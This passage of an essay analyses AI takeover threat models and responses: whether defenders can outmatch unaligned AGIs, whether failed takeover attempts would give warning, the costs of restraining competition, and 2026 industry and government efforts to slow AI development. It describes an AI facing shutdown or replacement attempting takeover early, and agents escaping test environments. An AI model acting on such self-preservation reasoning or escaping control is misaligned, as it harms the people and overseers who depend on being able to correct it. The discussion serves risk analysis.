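That leaves extreme measures, some of which fit Christiano's plan much better than others. People could forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI, which would at least give them time to think. They could build a massive defence system. Or they could rely on a friendly AGI that isn't corrigible, and so doesn't wait for permission. The last option largely gives up the chance to decide later what they want, because people would have to get such an AI's values right at the start.

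A defence also has to keep working as more AGIs are built. In a discussion of *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, one participant pointed out that every AGI after the first must either be safe or be stopped by those that already exist. If people and their AI systems had a 99% chance of catching each dangerous AGI, they would still have about an 18% chance of missing at least one of twenty.

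### Whether warnings would come first

The best reply to the first-strike objection is that a dangerous AI may not be able to wait until it is strong. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* notes that an AI that expects its developers to shut it down or delete it might prefer a small chance of success to certain defeat. It cites the philosopher Toby Ord's point that a model facing replacement within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance. The AI might also misjudge its strength, or want much less than control of the world.

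An early, failed takeover attempt helps people only if they respond to it. If ten models in turn each had a 5% chance of taking over and nobody changed anything after the failures, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 40%. An AI that expected its successors to share its goals would also have less reason to attempt a takeover early.

The Hugging Face break-in was an early warning of this kind. It caused little economic damage and hurt nobody, and it helped persuade Amodei to call for slower development. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet. But a warning doesn't guarantee an effective response. Fortune (2026) later ran a headline saying that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a secure test environment again and that the company was pausing training for a second time.

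Once defenders notice the danger, whether they can win depends on how much stronger they are than the attackers. In another forum debate, an optimist argued that people could hold off unaligned AIs if their advantage were like that of the United States over North Korea, rather than over Russia. The reply was that attackers rarely have an unlimited advantage, but some defences may still need more resources or intelligence than a civilization has.

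*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* asks where AI would help defenders enough to overcome the attacker's advantage of needing only one weak point. In those areas, people might rely less on pauses and other hard-to-reach agreements. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei likewise expects carefully built AI to be among the best tools against AI that others build carelessly or misuse.

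But a thorough defence may be hard to tell apart from control. *Michael Thiessen's Shortform* describes an AI guarding a house. A hostile AI could cut off the power or destroy the guard's processor with a laser from a distance, so to make the house truly safe, the guard would have to watch and control a much larger part of the world, possibly all of it. A commenter on *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* thinks people will probably either stop AGI from spreading or submit to a benevolent takeover.

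### What limiting competition would involve

The majority might have to control people as well as machines. Carlsmith considers this problem for any set of values that would beat good ones in open competition. People would have to prevent anyone from creating agents with those values, or keep those agents from becoming powerful enough to matter. A government might ban locust-like agents. It might also limit population growth, the settlement of space, technological progress or the build-up of weapons.

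Carlsmith finds this frightening. He compares it to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. People might want similar powers for other reasons, such as stopping anyone from creating minds that enjoy cruelty or from using a technology that could destroy the world, but these reasons don't make the powers any safer.

He also isn't sure that such control is possible. The authorities would need great foresight and would have to survive internal conflicts and unforeseen changes. Competition also happens at many levels at once. For example, a government could forbid companies to build power-seeking AI and still reward the officials who most enjoy power. Agents can also come to value power for its own sake gradually, so a ban on fully formed locusts might come too late.

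If control is possible, people may still not get the kind they wanted. It might be totalitarian, or merely incompetent. Carlsmith mentions the vices of guilds and monopolies, which do their work badly and keep out anyone who might do it better. He especially fears a world that stops growing, learning and experimenting.

Carlsmith still concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of this restraint. An audience member said this sounded much like what liberal democracies already do with capitalism, and Carlsmith agreed that his view wasn't far from that. Another suggested allowing every kind of value except the locusts'. Carlsmith thought narrow bans would help if people had first gone through the other ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail.

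A third questioner said that a civilization that had limited its own competitiveness could lose to aliens that hadn't. Carlsmith accepted this but guessed that life is so rare that no aliens are within reach.

### Whether restraint keeps options open

Some restraint helps people decide later. A fifty-year ban on launching probes to other galaxies would delay settlement very little on the timescale of the universe, and a later generation could lift it. But if AI systems enforced a ban forever, even against everyone's wishes, it would be the kind of permanent decision that people were trying to postpone.

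Temporary powers could become permanent. Suppose unrestrained competition would lose 20% of the future's value. An authority could prevent this, but each year it has a 1% chance of becoming a tyranny that nobody can remove and that destroys all of that value. The chance of tyranny is about 10% after ten years and 26% after thirty. On these figures, restraint is worthwhile only if people finish deciding within about 22 years. Christiano imagined deliberation taking at least ten years and perhaps a generation, so the risk could outweigh the benefit.

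Restraint can also harm the deliberation it protects. Suppose that under competition, people who wait would keep 80% of their resources and have an 80% chance of finding the right values. Waiting would then be worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If an authority's strict control let them keep all their resources but suppressed so much argument and experiment that the chance fell to 60%, waiting would be worth only 0.6.

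The safest restraint would therefore be narrow and easy to reverse, and would target irreversible acts such as releasing a pathogen. Censoring opinions or stopping research in general would be much harder to justify. But if Thiessen is right about what defence requires, enforcing even a narrow rule may require very broad surveillance. A majority could use the same surveillance to find political dissidents as well as an unaligned AI, and if it can stop the AI, it can usually stop the dissidents too.

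### Attempts to slow down in 2026

AI companies and governments tried several times to coordinate in 2026. These attempts give some idea of how readily powerful rivals act together when many of them say they fear the same danger, though none was a contest with a hidden AI.

In July, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI research. Amodei followed on 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps:

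1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances unchecked.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

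Anthropic committed to the first step immediately because it didn't need anyone else's consent, but the other two steps depend on others. A company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors, whereas Amodei thought a coordinated slowdown would let companies make time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage. Carlsmith is optimistic about this kind of agreement to end an arms race.

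Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly expressed agreement on the same day (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued on behalf of a proposed class of subscribers across the United States. They alleged that these responses were part of an illegal agreement among competitors that would slow progress and so make subscriptions less valuable.

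The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself, and *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* reports that they don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. They object to rivals who "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". The plaintiffs' lead lawyer shares some of the fears that motivated Amodei, but warned that AI could kill everyone if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety.

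Antitrust law thus creates a problem that Christiano's remedies don't address. Societies have good reason to stop powerful companies from acting together, because this usually harms their customers. But the same rules can hinder rivals that want to cooperate against a common danger. Amodei had foreseen this and asked the government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them.

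A slowdown also affects the companies differently. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is likely to produce the worst outcomes, but points out that Anthropic was in the lead when its chief executive called for a slower pace. If everyone slows down equally, the leader stays ahead. A company in second place may therefore see even a sincere safety proposal as an attempt to keep it there. Karpf also doubts that the industry should police itself at all.

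On 29 September, the government brought six AI companies together to sign an accord with President Trump on "Super Intelligence" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies promised internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards. The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), though the White House was considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

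Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies had accepted more checking, but not a slower pace. Nobody can enforce a limit on the pace without checking what the others are doing. Checking is also the easier part of Amodei's plan, since a company can accept auditors without falling behind.

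By November, Amodei was proposing legislation. His second essay outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators, limit how far AI can take over its own development, and control the pace of progress more generally. A law would bind companies that would rather not slow down, and the plaintiffs accept calls for one. Meanwhile, Anthropic delayed its next model. This shows that a leading company will make some sacrifice without waiting for a rival, but it doesn't show how large a sacrifice the company could sustain.

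Governments have agreed on less. The United States and China took steps in September towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei welcomes these steps in his second essay. A hotline could help each country notice a dangerous AI sooner, but it wouldn't oblige either to stop one.

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts much closer cooperation once governments understand the danger. It argues that any country that believed superintelligence would kill everyone would want to join a ban and help enforce it. Its example is North Korea, which defied international law to build nuclear weapons but has never used them against its enemies. The example is only partly reassuring, because a ban on superintelligence would have to stop countries from building it, and international law did not stop North Korea from building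 nuclear weapons.

The argument also depends on governments agreeing about the risk. Amodei takes the danger seriously enough to delay a model, yet he considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. He also believes careful developers can make powerful AI safe. People who disagree about the risk may agree to inspect one another long before they agree to stop.
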